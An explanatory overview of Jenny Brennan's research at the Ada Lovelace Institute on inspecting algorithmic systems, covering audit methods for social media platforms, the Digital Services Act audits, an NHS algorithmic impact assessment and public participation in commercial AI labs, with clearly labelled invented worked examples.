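# Jenny Brennan: research on algorithm accountability and AI evaluation

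## Who is Jenny Brennan, and what is known of the career?

Jenny Brennan is a data engineer turned researcher who has worked on ways to inspect and assess algorithmic systems (software that makes or shapes decisions, together with the people and organisation using it). Until March 2023 Brennan was a Senior Researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body on data and AI, and led its work on "ethics and accountability in practice". An April 2024 Google DeepMind report on testing advanced AI models lists a Jenny Brennan as one of its three lead authors.

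The work matters because lawmakers were writing audits of algorithms into law before anyone had agreed how to carry one out. While the European Union was negotiating the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, the Institute's *Getting under the hood of big tech* (2022) pointed out that there was no agreed method for auditing even one platform on one issue, such as hate speech on Facebook. The Institute had started on that problem with *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a guide to terms and methods that it wrote with DataKind UK, a charity that lends data scientists to social organisations. The UK's competition regulator cited the guide in a January 2021 report on how algorithms can harm consumers. The Institute's case study of the guide's influence also lists a joint letter to the European Commission, and a paper by five civil society groups that adopted its preference for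 the word "inspection" over "audit". The Institute was assessing its own influence, and outsiders can't easily check the five-group paper because it was a confidential briefing. The regulator's citation is firmer evidence that the guide reached the policymakers it was meant for.

### Algorithmic accountability and the Institute

Algorithmic accountability means arrangements that require those who build or use an algorithmic system to explain its effects and answer for them. On the page for its programme *Ethics and accountability in practice*, the Institute distinguishes accountability as a virtue that developers try to have from accountability as an institutional mechanism for holding them to account. The Institute uses the second sense, in which an "actor" has to explain and justify its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

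Arrangements often lack one of these parts. When a company publishes a list of ethical principles, there is no forum because the company isn't explaining itself to anyone in particular. A journalist who exposes a biased hiring tool can pass judgment, but the company doesn't have to reply and may face nothing worse than bad press. The Institute's healthcare study, which Brennan presented in February 2022, comes closer to the full mechanism. Developers who want medical images from the National Health Service (NHS) would describe the likely effects of their systems, and a committee that includes two patients would see this description before deciding on access.

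A forum such as a regulator also needs a way to examine a system, or it has to take the developer's word for what the system does. Brennan's research centred on methods for examining systems.

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Institute in 2018 with a commitment of £5 million over five years. In the Foundation's announcement, a trustee cited two events from that month, the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car and the revelations about Cambridge Analytica's alleged use of Facebook data, as signs that public scrutiny tends to come only after something has gone wrong. The Foundation wanted the Institute to bring different groups together on the ethics of data and AI, gather evidence on how these technologies affect society, and promote practices that deserve public trust. The Institute's founding partners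 included the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI) and techUK, the trade association for British technology companies.

Nuffield remains the main funder. The Institute's *Our funders* page also lists funding from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation. In its *Strategy 2025-28*, the Institute describes itself as independent of government and the technology industry. The research council distributes public money, so independence from government depends more on who sets the research agenda than on the source of all the funding. The Institute is stricter about industry. It studies technology companies and works with them on research, but takes no funding from them.

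The organisation where Brennan led a research programme has no legal power over anyone, so its reports are proposals to people who do have some power, such as regulators, ministers, health services and companies. Her programme studied what accountability should look like when an organisation builds or buys an AI system, who is accountable to whom, and whether the available practices work. Staff used surveys, interviews, ethnography, workshops and case studies.

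### The career in order

The fullest account of Brennan's career is the Institute's short staff page. According to the page, Brennan worked in data engineering at Twitter (now X) and at Entrepreneur First, a company that backs people to found technology start-ups. Data engineers build and run the systems that collect, store and move an organisation's data. Brennan also consulted for early-stage start-ups on projects ranging from AI personal assistants to software for children learning to code. The Institute gives no dates and does not say whether the consulting came before, between or during the two engineering jobs.

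Brennan's engineering background fits the later research, since several ways of inspecting an online platform consist largely of writing a program to collect and compare posts or search results. The Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) uses Twitter's developer interface as its example of how outside programs obtain a platform's data. That may be coincidence, since Twitter's interface was an obvious example.

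No public profile of Brennan gives a start date at the Institute. The earliest dated work listed on the staff page is *Facial recognition*, the Institute's short guide to terms, from 13 November 2019. If Brennan worked on it as a member of staff, the job had begun by late 2019. This is only a reasonable guess, because the guide uses "we" throughout and names no author.

The earliest dated use of the title Senior Researcher is in techUK's *Event round-up* of a lunchtime lecture on healthcare AI, which lists Brennan as a speaker under that title on Wednesday 9 February. The write-up omits the year, but 9 February fell on a Wednesday in 2022, and the Institute published the study under discussion that month. VentureBeat's undated guest-author profile has the same title and almost the same wording as the Institute's staff page. The two probably share an origin, so the profile adds little confirmation.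 Neither includes an earlier job title at the Institute or any education.

Brennan left the Institute in March 2023. One study from Brennan's time there, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), came out that June. It examines public participation in commercial AI labs and lists Brennan as fourth author. The team held its interviews between September 2022 and January 2023, and the paper describes all four authors as employees of the research institute "at the time of research", which agrees with the staff page.

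The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Jenny Brennan*, lists *Going public* and a Google DeepMind report of April 2024, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* by Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024), under one person. The entry also includes two more papers from 2024, on the language model RecurrentGemma and the image generator Imagen 3. dblp can merge people who share a name, and the entry gives no affiliation or personal page to confirm that this is one person, but the dates and subject fit. The two organisations had also been in contact earlier, when William Isaac of Google DeepMind, a senior author of the 2024 report, gave feedback on a draft of *Facial recognition* in 2019. Brennan most likely moved from the Institute to Google DeepMind between March 2023 and April 2024, though none of these documents records the move.

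### Brennan's own statement of aims

Brennan wrote a first-person directory entry for the A+ Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for inclusive algorithms. The entry describes research towards "a positive and inclusive vision" of how citizens deal with the state through data and AI. The research had recently focused on methods for evaluating how algorithmic systems affect society, and on "bridging computer science and policy discussions" about audit and impact assessment.

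That last aim addresses a practical problem with the word "audit". The Institute and DataKind UK found in their 2020 guide that computer scientists tend to use it for a narrow test of one hypothesis about a system, while in ordinary usage it suggests something as broad as a financial audit. A minister and an engineer can therefore agree that a system needs an audit but have quite different exercises in mind.

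Brennan linked the research to the Alliance's first goal, which is to get guidelines adopted that make automated decision-making accountable and transparent in the public and private sectors. In the same entry, Brennan mentioned spending "a lot of time" outside the day job teaching women and non-binary people to code, to widen access, power and representation. The entry is undated, but its headline, about making data and AI work for people and society, is close to the Institute's mission statement, which suggests that Brennan wrote it while working there.

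### Signed, featured and programme work

It is hard to credit Brennan with particular outputs because the Institute issues many of its publications under its own name. *Examining the Black Box*, for example, is presented as a joint product of the Institute and DataKind UK. It thanks nine contributors and readers by name, and Brennan is not among them. The omission proves little about whether Brennan was an author, since authors seldom thank themselves.

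The evidence falls into three grades. The strongest is work that lists Brennan as an author, though authorship can reflect very different amounts of work. *Going public* is unusually clear about who did what. Lara Groves led the interviews and coded the transcripts, while Aidan Peppin and Brennan supported the interviewing. Brennan is one of three lead authors among the nineteen people named on the Google DeepMind report, which implies a large share of the work but doesn't show which parts.

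The Institute displays five featured works on Brennan's staff page, including a *Going public* with a slightly different subtitle from the signed paper. The list shows that the Institute associates Brennan with a publication, but not whether Brennan wrote it, managed it or contributed a part. For one of the five, the healthcare study *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), techUK describes Brennan and Groves as the researchers who carried out the work with the NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI unit. techUK's write-up gets Groves's first name wrong, so it isn't fully reliable, but it is specific about who did the study. Among the featured works that Brennan did not visibly sign, this study has the strongest evidence of Brennan's involvement.

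Programme work is anything that the Institute files under *Ethics and accountability in practice* but does not feature on Brennan's page. Being filed there is weak evidence that Brennan wrote a report, since people who lead a programme may edit a report, commission it or merely know of it. Groves and colleagues cite one of the programme's reports, *Participatory data stewardship*, under the name of Reema Patel and others. Another, *Looking before we leap* (2022), drew on case studies that the Institute developed with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, so even more people share the credit. The date Brennan took charge is also missing, so the 2020 guide may predate that.

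A report's absence from the staff page should not count heavily against it, because the page lists only a selection of five items. It omits *Technical methods for regulatory inspection*, even though that report's subject matches the page's description of Brennan's research almost word for word.

The table gives each work the strongest grade the evidence supports. It dates *Examining the Black Box* to April 2020. The Institute's programme page lists March, but the guide's endnotes cite web pages that the team consulted on 22 April.

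| Grade | Date | Work | Link to Brennan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | June 2023 | Groves and colleagues, *Going public* | Fourth of four authors |
| Signed | April 2024 | Weidinger and colleagues, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations* | One of three lead authors, at Google DeepMind |
| Signed | 2024 | *RecurrentGemma* and *Imagen 3* | One name in a long author list, according to dblp |
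| Featured | 13 November 2019 | *Facial recognition* | Staff page |
| Featured | February 2022 | *Algorithmic impact assessment* | Staff page and techUK lecture |
| Featured | 15 March 2022 | *Getting under the hood of big tech* | Staff page |
| Featured | No date on the staff page | *AI assurance?* | Staff page |
| Programme | April 2020 | *Examining the Black Box* | Programme page |
| Programme | 2021 | *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* | Programme page |
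| Programme | 2021 | *Participatory data stewardship* | Programme page; Reema Patel is the first-named author |
| Programme | December 2021 | *Technical methods for regulatory inspection* | Programme page |
| Programme | 13 December 2022 | *Looking before we leap* | Programme page |

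## How can a regulator or researcher inspect an algorithm?

An inspector has to know what a system does before choosing how to test it, and the everyday name for a technology is often too vague to show this. People use "facial recognition" for unlocking a phone, checking a customer's age at a self-checkout or searching shop camera footage for known shoplifters. In *Facial recognition*, its November 2019 guide to terms, the Ada Lovelace Institute distinguished these systems by the task the software performs, the data it works on, where and how an organisation deploys it, and whose purpose it serves.

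Apple's Face ID and Facewatch, a security system for businesses, differ on all four. Face ID compares a face with one identity to decide whether the person holding the phone is who they claim to be, a task the Institute calls identification for authorisation. Facewatch does matching, which means comparing faces in a shop's camera footage with a watchlist of "persons of interest". Phone owners choose to look into the camera, at close range and for their own convenience. Shoppers may not know a camera is filming them, the light and angle vary, and the system serves the shop.

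The errors have different consequences too. A false match on a phone lets a stranger in, but in a shop it could get an innocent customer thrown out. A regulator would learn little about either error from a single accuracy figure for "facial recognition".

### Two terms for four exercises

*Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, distinguishes four kinds of assessment that people had been describing with only two terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment".

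| Term in use | Approach | When | Who does it | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm audit | Bias audit | After launch | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | Test one hypothesis by comparing inputs with outputs |
| Algorithm audit | Regulatory inspection | After launch, possibly continuing | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | Check a whole system against rules or norms |
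| Algorithmic impact assessment | Risk assessment | Before launch, possibly continuing | Those who build or commission the system | Look for possible effects on society and ways to reduce harm |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Impact evaluation | After launch | Researchers, policymakers | Measure the effects on a population |

Bias audits developed from field experiments in social science, such as sending employers identical job applications under different names. The auditor needs no access to the code and usually no cooperation from the company. But an audit tests only the hypothesis the auditor started with, so one that finds a hiring tool treats men and women alike could still miss discrimination by race.

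An impact evaluation has a wider scope. In one, Stanford researchers compared outcomes for children before and after Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-protection call screeners a computer-generated risk score. They found that screeners' decisions to investigate became moderately more accurate, while their decisions to turn cases away became slightly less accurate.

The guide's example of a bias audit is Gender Shades, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through each product and compared the gender it returned with the photograph's label. MIT News reported that the error rate for light-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it was above 20% in one product and above 34% in the other two.

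Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The abstract gives these figures as plain percentages, so they are easy to misread as relative cuts. From a starting rate of 34%, a fall of 30.4 points leaves about 4%, whereas a relative cut of 30.4% would leave about 24%.

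Raji and Buolamwini thought that naming the products and testing competitors side by side had put pressure on the companies. The result is good evidence that a narrow audit can change a product even when the auditors have no legal power. It is weaker evidence that the software improved more generally, since the companies knew what kind of test they had failed.

### What an inspector needs to see

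A regulatory inspector may look at an algorithm's code as well as its inputs and outputs, speak to developers and users, and study how staff work with the system. The Ada Lovelace Institute partnered with Reset, an organisation that works on the governance of digital information markets, to work out how regulators could do this. In August 2020 they invited regulators, policymakers, academics and data scientists to a workshop on COVID-19 misinformation. The resulting briefing, *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), names no individual authors.

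Participants wanted three kinds of evidence: a platform's policies, the processes that put them into effect, and the outcomes. Facebook's policy was to remove false claims that health organisations had identified as harmful. Evidence about its process would include who flags a post, which languages the reviewers speak and when software acts alone. For outcomes, the briefing cited a study by the campaign group Avaaz of 100 pieces of coronavirus misinformation on Facebook, which had an estimated 117 million views. Of the misinformation Avaaz analysed, 41% was still on the platform without a warning label, which an inspector could not have learned from the policy alone.

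Most ways of getting evidence depend on the company. Internal documents describe how a system is supposed to behave. Datasets go out of date, and a platform can choose what goes into them. Interviews with engineers can quickly reveal the trade-offs behind a design, but employees may feel pressure from their employer, and some don't fully understand what their own system does.

The Institute and Reset therefore recommended giving the regulator compulsory powers to inspect all three kinds of evidence and the right to bring in outside experts. Workshop participants also warned that governments might misuse such powers to suppress speech. The briefing doesn't work out a safeguard against this, beyond suggesting an independent body to review the regulator.

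### Six methods for social media

On 9 December 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute followed the briefing with a longer survey of techniques, *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms*. Its acknowledgements list Aneesh Pappu as lead author, "with substantive contributions" from Brennan, Andrew Strait, Imogen Parker and Elliot Jones. The acknowledgements are firmer evidence of Brennan's involvement than the report's place on a programme page. Krueger's (2022) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute names only Pappu, which is consistent with a lead author and four contributors.

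The Institute adapted the six methods from academic surveys by Christian Sandvig and colleagues and by Jack Bandy. It added an explanation of how a regulator could use each one and which obstacles legal powers would remove.

In a code audit, the inspector reads the program itself or pseudocode, a plain-English description of its steps. This is the most direct way to learn what the engineers meant a system to do. Researchers who read the code of open-source news apps found that one used people's Facebook likes to decide which stories were relevant to them. Another team reviewed a DNA forensics program and found an undisclosed function that dropped data and could wrongly include people whose DNA did not match.

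The code of large platforms is much harder to read. Individual engineers rarely understand all of it, and harm tends to come from the way code, data and users interact, so a regulator is unlikely to find a line that someone wrote to cause harm. The Institute concluded that an inspector would probably learn about as much by interviewing the product and engineering teams as by reading the code. It still considered the code useful for checking whether the company's description was accurate.

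A regulator or researcher can survey users without the platform's help. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, ran a survey in 2020 in which people reported social media as one of their largest sources of COVID-19 misinformation. But people forget what they saw, or give the answer they think the researcher wants, so surveys are better for deciding what to investigate than for proving what an algorithm did.

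Scraping and API audits both collect content in bulk. A scraper is a program that reads web pages as a visitor would see them. An API, or application programming interface, lets a platform send data directly to other programs. One team scraped the freelance marketplaces TaskRabbit and Fiverr to see whether workers' gender and race correlated with their ratings and search rankings. One such study had no location data, which is a serious gap because in a segregated city, a preference for hiring nearby workers can look like a preference for one race.

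Scrapers also break when a platform changes its page layout. An API is more stable, and Gender Shades used one for each product, but the platform decides what the API provides. A regulator could order a platform to build an API for inspectors, but would then have to check that it returned the same results as the public site.

In a sock-puppet audit, programs pose as users. The auditor can vary one characteristic and hold the rest constant, so this method comes closest to an experiment. In a study of online housing markets, for instance, researchers built puppets with the browsing habits of people of different races and genders and compared the advertising each received. However, a puppet's behavior is only a guess at how a real person behaves.

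Crowd-sourced audits use real people instead. The Markup, an American news organisation, paid more than 2,000 Facebook and YouTube users to install a browser that recorded what the platforms showed them. The Institute reported that some researchers consider this the most promising method. It captures what people experience, but it is expensive, and at the time of the report the tools had worked only on desktop computers, not phones. It also can't isolate a cause, because people who differ in age or politics also differ in their friends and habits. The Markup had to keep rewriting its software as Facebook's pages changed, and later reported that one change was blocking outside data collection.

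### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a video platform recommends more harmful content to accounts registered to 13-year-olds than to adult accounts. The platform and numbers in this example are invented.

The regulator sets up 200 sock puppets, half registered as 13-year-olds and half as 30-year-olds. Everything else is the same, including location, device, time of day and a script that plays every third video. Each puppet records its first 500 recommendations. Reviewers then use a written definition to label every video as harmful or not, without knowing which kind of account received it.

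The child accounts receive 1,500 harmful recommendations out of 50,000, or 3%. The adult accounts receive 1,000 out of 50,000, or 2%. That is an average of 15 per child account and 10 per adult account, a difference of 5.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the regulator should compare accounts rather than individual videos, because playing one harmful video may lead the system to recommend several more. If the count has a standard deviation of 8 across the accounts in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(8²/100 + 8²/100), or about 1.13. The 95% confidence interval is then about 2.8 to 7.2 extra harmful videos per 500, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Treating all 100,000 recommendations as independent would give an interval of about 4.0 to 6.0, which is too narrow.

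Because the regulator varied only the registered age, the test supports the claim that registering an age of 13 causes more harmful recommendations for accounts that behave like the test accounts. Real 13-year-olds may behave differently, for example by skipping videos that the test accounts played, so a crowd-sourced panel of teenagers could find a rate of only 1% and both results could be right. To find out why age makes a difference, the regulator would have to question the engineers or read a description of the code.

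None of these methods can settle whether 3% is unlawful. That depends on a standard, and someone has to write it.

### Who writes the standard

*Getting under the hood of big tech*, the Institute's March 2022 article on the European Union's Digital Services Act, warned that platforms could end up setting the terms of their own inspection. Lawmakers wanted audits to monitor platforms continuously, investigate suspected breaches and check compliance every year, but the draft left the details to voluntary industry standards. National governments in the EU Council also wanted to emphasise "best industry practices". The Institute also criticised lawmakers for overlooking the expertise of academics, journalists and civil society groups.

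It argued for detailed guidelines and for several kinds of auditor who could check one another's work. A platform can audit itself, as Twitter did when it found that its algorithm amplified posts from the political right more than the left in six of seven countries. It can also pay another organisation, as Facebook did for a civil rights audit published in 2020. Or an outsider can investigate independently, as The Markup did when it found Facebook still recommending health groups after the company had committed to stop.

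Brennan argued for UK algorithm audits in the *New Statesman* article *Why Ofcom needs clear powers to audit Big Tech's algorithms*, written in the week that a joint parliamentary committee reported on the Online Safety Bill, the UK's planned law on online harms. The article describes the inspection of social media algorithms as an essential but often overlooked part of the Bill. In written evidence to Parliament, the Ada Lovelace Institute also said Ofcom should be able to penalise platforms that disrupt independent audits or refuse to conduct them.

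### Audits as a business

In 2021, the Institute recommended that governments encourage a marketplace of independent auditors. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, gave reasons to doubt that auditors in such a market would be very independent. They reviewed the audit rules in the Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, and warned that the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) could come to dominate the market.

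Terzis and colleagues base their argument on the incentives in the European rules. A platform appoints its own auditor and may choose the firm that already audits its accounts. They asked whether PwC or EY would think carefully before publishing a negative report on Meta's or Google's recommender systems. The platform also drafts the benchmarks for its own compliance. An auditor can record reservations about those benchmarks and still give a "positive with comments" verdict. In the invented example, a platform that set its own limit at 5% would pass with a rate of 3%.

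The European rules also let auditors leave out anything they could not audit, as long as they explain why. Terzis and colleagues expected firms to use this exception for the hardest social questions, such as how a recommender system affects public debate. In a joint statement, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics raised a similar worry about audits that platforms pay for, and asked who would audit the auditors.

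This criticism applies only partly to the Institute's proposal. The Institute had warned about industry standards two years earlier, and it wanted regulators to vet and approve auditors. The Digital Services Act instead sets criteria for independence and lets the platform appoint its auditor. But the Institute treated commercial auditing mainly as an opportunity, citing a forecast of the market's size, and said little about what happens when an auditor depends on a platform for future work.

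The first audit reports under the Act came out at the end of 2024, and they support much of the warning. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) reviewed most of them and found that the Big Four accounting firms had produced the majority. Holznagel judged the reports "not very ambitious" in many ways. They had unjustified gaps, and the auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to assess wider risks to society, especially from recommender systems. Sock puppets and user panels are well suited to testing those systems, so a lack of techniques can't fully explain that reluctance.

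Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that platforms and auditors also differed in how they defined key terms and measured the performance of recommender systems. A good result for one platform is therefore of little use in comparing it with another. The reports did have some value for outsiders. Holznagel noted that they disclosed the compliance benchmarks platforms had set for themselves, which critics can now challenge. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, proposed algorithmic auditing of social media to strengthen compliance with the Act, which is close to what the Institute had recommended before the law passed.

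Terzis and colleagues suggested an easier improvement that needs no new law. Regulators could publish a list of the information they expect auditors to see, and require auditors to report every document they asked for but did not get.

In the UK, Ofcom can order a report from an outside expert, whom the Online Safety Act calls a "skilled person", or send its own authorised staff to inspect a company. The Act requires no yearly audit, and Ofcom's draft guidance said it would typically keep these powers for more serious cases. For adults the Act deals mainly with illegal content, but for children it also covers legal content that may harm them, so Ofcom could have reason to order a test comparing child and adult accounts. The European audits are a better guide to how compulsory auditing works in practice, because they happen every year and the reports are public.

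The Digital Services Act lets independent researchers vetted by a regulator obtain platform data to study risks to society. The Online Safety Act created no equivalent right, and only required Ofcom to report on researchers' access and publish guidance.

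## How can harm be assessed early, and who should take part?

A regulator that tests a video platform with sock puppet accounts finds harmful recommendations after children have seen them. An algorithmic impact assessment can start before launch, when developers can still change the design or drop the project. But developers then have to imagine harms nobody has seen yet, and they have an incentive to find few.

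Brennan worked on this problem in *Algorithmic impact assessment: a case study in healthcare*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published on 8 February 2022. The institute credits Lara Groves as lead author, with "substantive contributions" from Brennan, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Aidan Peppin and Andrew Strait. Raji had co-written *Actionable Auditing*, and Strait and Brennan had both contributed to the report on inspecting social media.

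### Medical images as leverage

The Ada Lovelace Institute partnered with the NHS AI Lab, which was planning a National Medical Imaging Platform. The platform would collect chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from across the NHS so that companies and universities could train and test AI systems on them. It would build on the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, a narrower collection from the pandemic. Under the *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021), the Institute would interview likely users of the platform, develop a way to assess risk and publish the steps the Lab would need to take for a trial. The platform still did not exist when the report came out, so the case study covers the design of a process and has no results.

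The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 20 people, including clinicians, NHS staff and developers who might apply for images. They knew of only one working government scheme, Canada's, in which civil servants answer an online questionnaire about their own system and receive an impact score. Four completed Canadian assessments were public at the time.

UK law did not require an assessment of this kind, but the NHS could insist on one because developers wanted the images and a Data Access Committee would decide who got them. The Institute proposed a committee of at least eleven people, with an independent chair, academics from several fields, two staff from the Lab and two patient representatives.

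| Step | Who acts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reflexive exercise | Applicant's team | A completed template on intended uses, possible harms and remedies |
| 2. Filtering | Data Access Committee | A rejection or an invitation to the workshop |
| 3. Workshop | 8 to 12 patients and members of the public, convened by the Lab | A ranked list of harms and a rapporteur's account |
| 4. Synthesis | Applicant's team | A revised template that responds to the workshop |
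| 5. Decision | Data Access Committee | Access or refusal |
| 6. Publication | NHS AI Lab | The final template, with a contact for questions |
| 7. Revision | Applicant's team | A new version after two years or any major change |

### One applicant, step by step

Suppose a start-up is building software that flags possible lung tumours on chest X-rays so that radiologists can look at those images sooner. The company and its choices are invented, but the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed the procedure.

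The team spends three to five hours discussing and filling in the template, including the best and worst cases. For software that detects tumours, the best case is that patients with cancer start treatment earlier. The worst is that it misses more tumours in some ethnic groups and busy radiologists trust it anyway. This worry is realistic, since a December 2021 study cited in the report found that AI models for chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from marginalised groups. The team also records what the system needs around it to work. In Thailand, poor lighting and unreliable internet had disrupted clinics that used an AI eye scanner.

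An administrator checks that the template is complete. Committee members without a conflict of interest then read it. They can reject it if it is full of jargon or reveals a severe risk to patients, but the start-up passes this review.

At the three-hour workshop, the start-up has 20 minutes to explain its software in plain English and then takes questions. During the main discussion, its staff speak only if the facilitator needs a fact from them. One panellist asks what happens to a patient whom the software flags but who lives two hours from the nearest CT scanner. The panellists vote with sticky dots on which harms matter most, and this one, which was not in the start-up's template, comes near the top. An NHS rapporteur writes up the session, and the panellists check the account.

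In its revised template, the start-up promises to report accuracy separately for each ethnic group but leaves out the distance to the scanner, which it considers the hospital's problem. Panellists review its plans by email over two to four weeks and can tell the committee whether they think the tool should go ahead. Because the committee also has the rapporteur's account, it notices the omission and tells the start-up to address it. The start-up agrees to launch only in hospitals that can offer a prompt scan. A majority of the committee then votes to grant access, and the Lab publishes the assessment. When the start-up later adapts its software to read CT scans, it has to revise the assessment.

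Without the separate account of the workshop, the committee would have had only the applicant's template to read and might never have heard about the scanner.

In an earlier version of the process, applicants would have run their own workshops, but the researchers changed their minds after conducting interviews. Small companies struggled to recruit patients, and one interviewee asked, "Why would they want to talk to us?" A company that ran its own workshop could also play down what the panel said. The Institute therefore had the Lab run the workshops instead. The Lab would recruit a paid pool of 25 to 30 people and draw a different group from it for each application.

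The Institute estimated that paying panellists £20 to £30 an hour would cost £13,800 to £20,700 for a batch of five applications. Recruitment and administration would add £5,000 to £7,000. The pay estimate looks too high, because it assumes that all 30 people attend all five workshops, although the plan puts at most 12 in each. If 12 people attend each workshop and only those 12 review the applicant's plans, the total is 312 hours (60 for induction, 180 for workshops and 72 for reviews). Pay would then be £6,240 to £9,360, before staff time, venues and software.

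### Can an assessment stop a project?

The Ada Lovelace Institute took seriously the common objection that impact assessments produce documents and change nothing. A team might carefully record likely harms and launch anyway, or do a poor assessment and then cite it as justification. The Institute's main answer was the committee, which could refuse access to the images.

The committee could refuse a project access to NHS images, but a company with another source of images could continue without them. The committee would have no statutory basis and would depend on NHS funding. Being part of the NHS might also expose it to political pressure. The Institute conceded that the two patient representatives among the committee's eleven members might have little influence.

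Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *A relationship and not a thing*. (Emanuel Moss had also commented on a draft of the Institute's report.) Developers do most of the documenting, so they choose which effects to record. They may prefer not to look for harms, because a company can be liable for a danger it knew about and ignored. A regulator that relies on developers to oversee themselves also tends to adopt their priorities over time. Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the public must be able to hold the regulator to account too, usually through the courts. They were writing mainly about the United States, but the argument applies to any committee that judges developers.

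The NHS proposal partly answers this objection. Patients identify harms for themselves, so the developer no longer controls the whole record, and anyone can read the resulting assessment. But the draft terms of reference don't give patients a way to challenge it similar to the appeal they allow if the committee can't reach a majority, or if a "project lead" has grave concerns that a decision puts the project at unreasonable risk.

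Publication may also make applicants less candid. Some of the Institute's interviewees worried about revealing commercial secrets, and the Institute accepted that teams might write with public relations in mind. It responded by keeping technical detail out of the template and focusing on effects and intended use. This protects trade secrets but does little to discourage flattering accounts.

### What became of the NHS process

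NHS England said the assessment was being trialled for access to national imaging data, such as the pandemic database of chest images. Slides from Ipsos (2022) for a public dialogue with the Lab give the trial's start as spring 2022.

If the NHS published results from the trial, they are hard to find, and no project is known to have changed or stopped because of the assessment. A July 2026 copy of NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI* still describes the trial in the present tense, although NHS England's *NHS Lab AI Lab Ethics Initiative* says the programme it belonged to is complete. The larger platform may never have opened. In April 2025, NHS England's *AI Imaging* still described it as something the NHS was looking to create.

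A budget cut may be part of the explanation. The government had promised the Lab £250 million in 2019 but, according to Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*, later cut the total to £139 million. The Lab's budget also paid for the ethics programme and the chest-image database. The Institute had warned of this kind of risk, though there is no direct evidence that the cut ended the trial.

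An independent evaluation of the Lab came out on 29 April 2025. It called for national support to sustain AI projects, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* lists promising early financial and patient-care benefits, along with barriers to wider adoption. Those findings concern the Lab as a whole, so they can't show whether asking patients about an X-ray tool made it safer.

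The Institute also suggested that developers publish model cards, which are short standard descriptions of an AI model. This smaller recommendation may have been taken up more readily. NHS England has developed a template for model cards, but it may have got the idea elsewhere, since Google researchers had proposed them and other health researchers had already adapted them.

### Participation inside AI companies

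The NHS could make applicants face a panel of patients, but nobody can make a commercial AI lab do the same when it builds a product with its own data. In the conference paper *Going public*, Groves, Peppin, Strait and Brennan asked what such labs do when the choice is theirs.

The researchers held 12 interviews, each an hour long. Nine were with people working in commercial labs, from start-ups to large companies, and three were with outside experts. Groves applied 56 codes to the transcripts, such as "profit motive" and "compensating participants", and grouped the codes into six themes.

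Interviewees generally saw public participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but their companies did little of it. It was expensive, it depended on scattered individuals or teams, and some interviewees feared exploiting the people who took part. Companies also had no incentive to be open about using it. Groves and colleagues concluded that labs took a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the labs.

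Twelve interviews can't show how common any of this is, and three interviewees did not allow the researchers to quote them. The team also recruited through its own contacts and looked for people with a known interest in participatory or responsible AI. That probably makes the findings more worrying, because labs without such people are unlikely to be doing more.

These findings support the charge of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people mainly to look good. Groves and colleagues drew on Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, which ranks such exercises on eight rungs from manipulation to citizen control. They also used a five-level version from the Institute's *Participatory data stewardship*, in which an organisation may inform people, consult them, involve them, collaborate with them or empower them to decide. The NHS workshop fits the middle level,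 "involve", because patients deliberate and the developer has to answer them in front of a committee, but patients don't design the system or make the final decision.

The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledged in the healthcare study that, ideally, patients would help make design decisions and meet again before and after launch. Its safeguards against tokenism were more modest: pay, a safe setting for criticism, and a requirement that the developer respond. It also admitted that nothing guaranteed the product would change.

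In *Going public*, Groves and colleagues also found that participation works only with a clear understanding of where a system will be used. This makes it hardest to arrange for the models that may affect the most people. People can discuss an X-ray tool because they know roughly who will use it, on whom and for what. A general-purpose language model has no such specific setting, so even a lab with money and goodwill would find it unclear which public to invite or what to ask them.

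In December 2023, the Institute published a longer discussion paper from the same project, *Exploring public participation in commercial AI labs* (Groves, Strait and colleagues, 2023). It covers the same three questions: how labs understand participation, what they do and what gets in the way. Its library entry lists Brennan fifth of six authors, with Octavia Field Reid and Kira Allman as the new names. Brennan's staff page features this version.

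### Assessment as one part of assurance

Brennan's part in the remaining featured work, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), is harder to establish. It came out in July, four months after Brennan left, and no author appears on its cover. But many of its footnotes cite web pages that the researchers consulted between January and March 2023, so at least some of the research took place while Brennan was still leading the programme.

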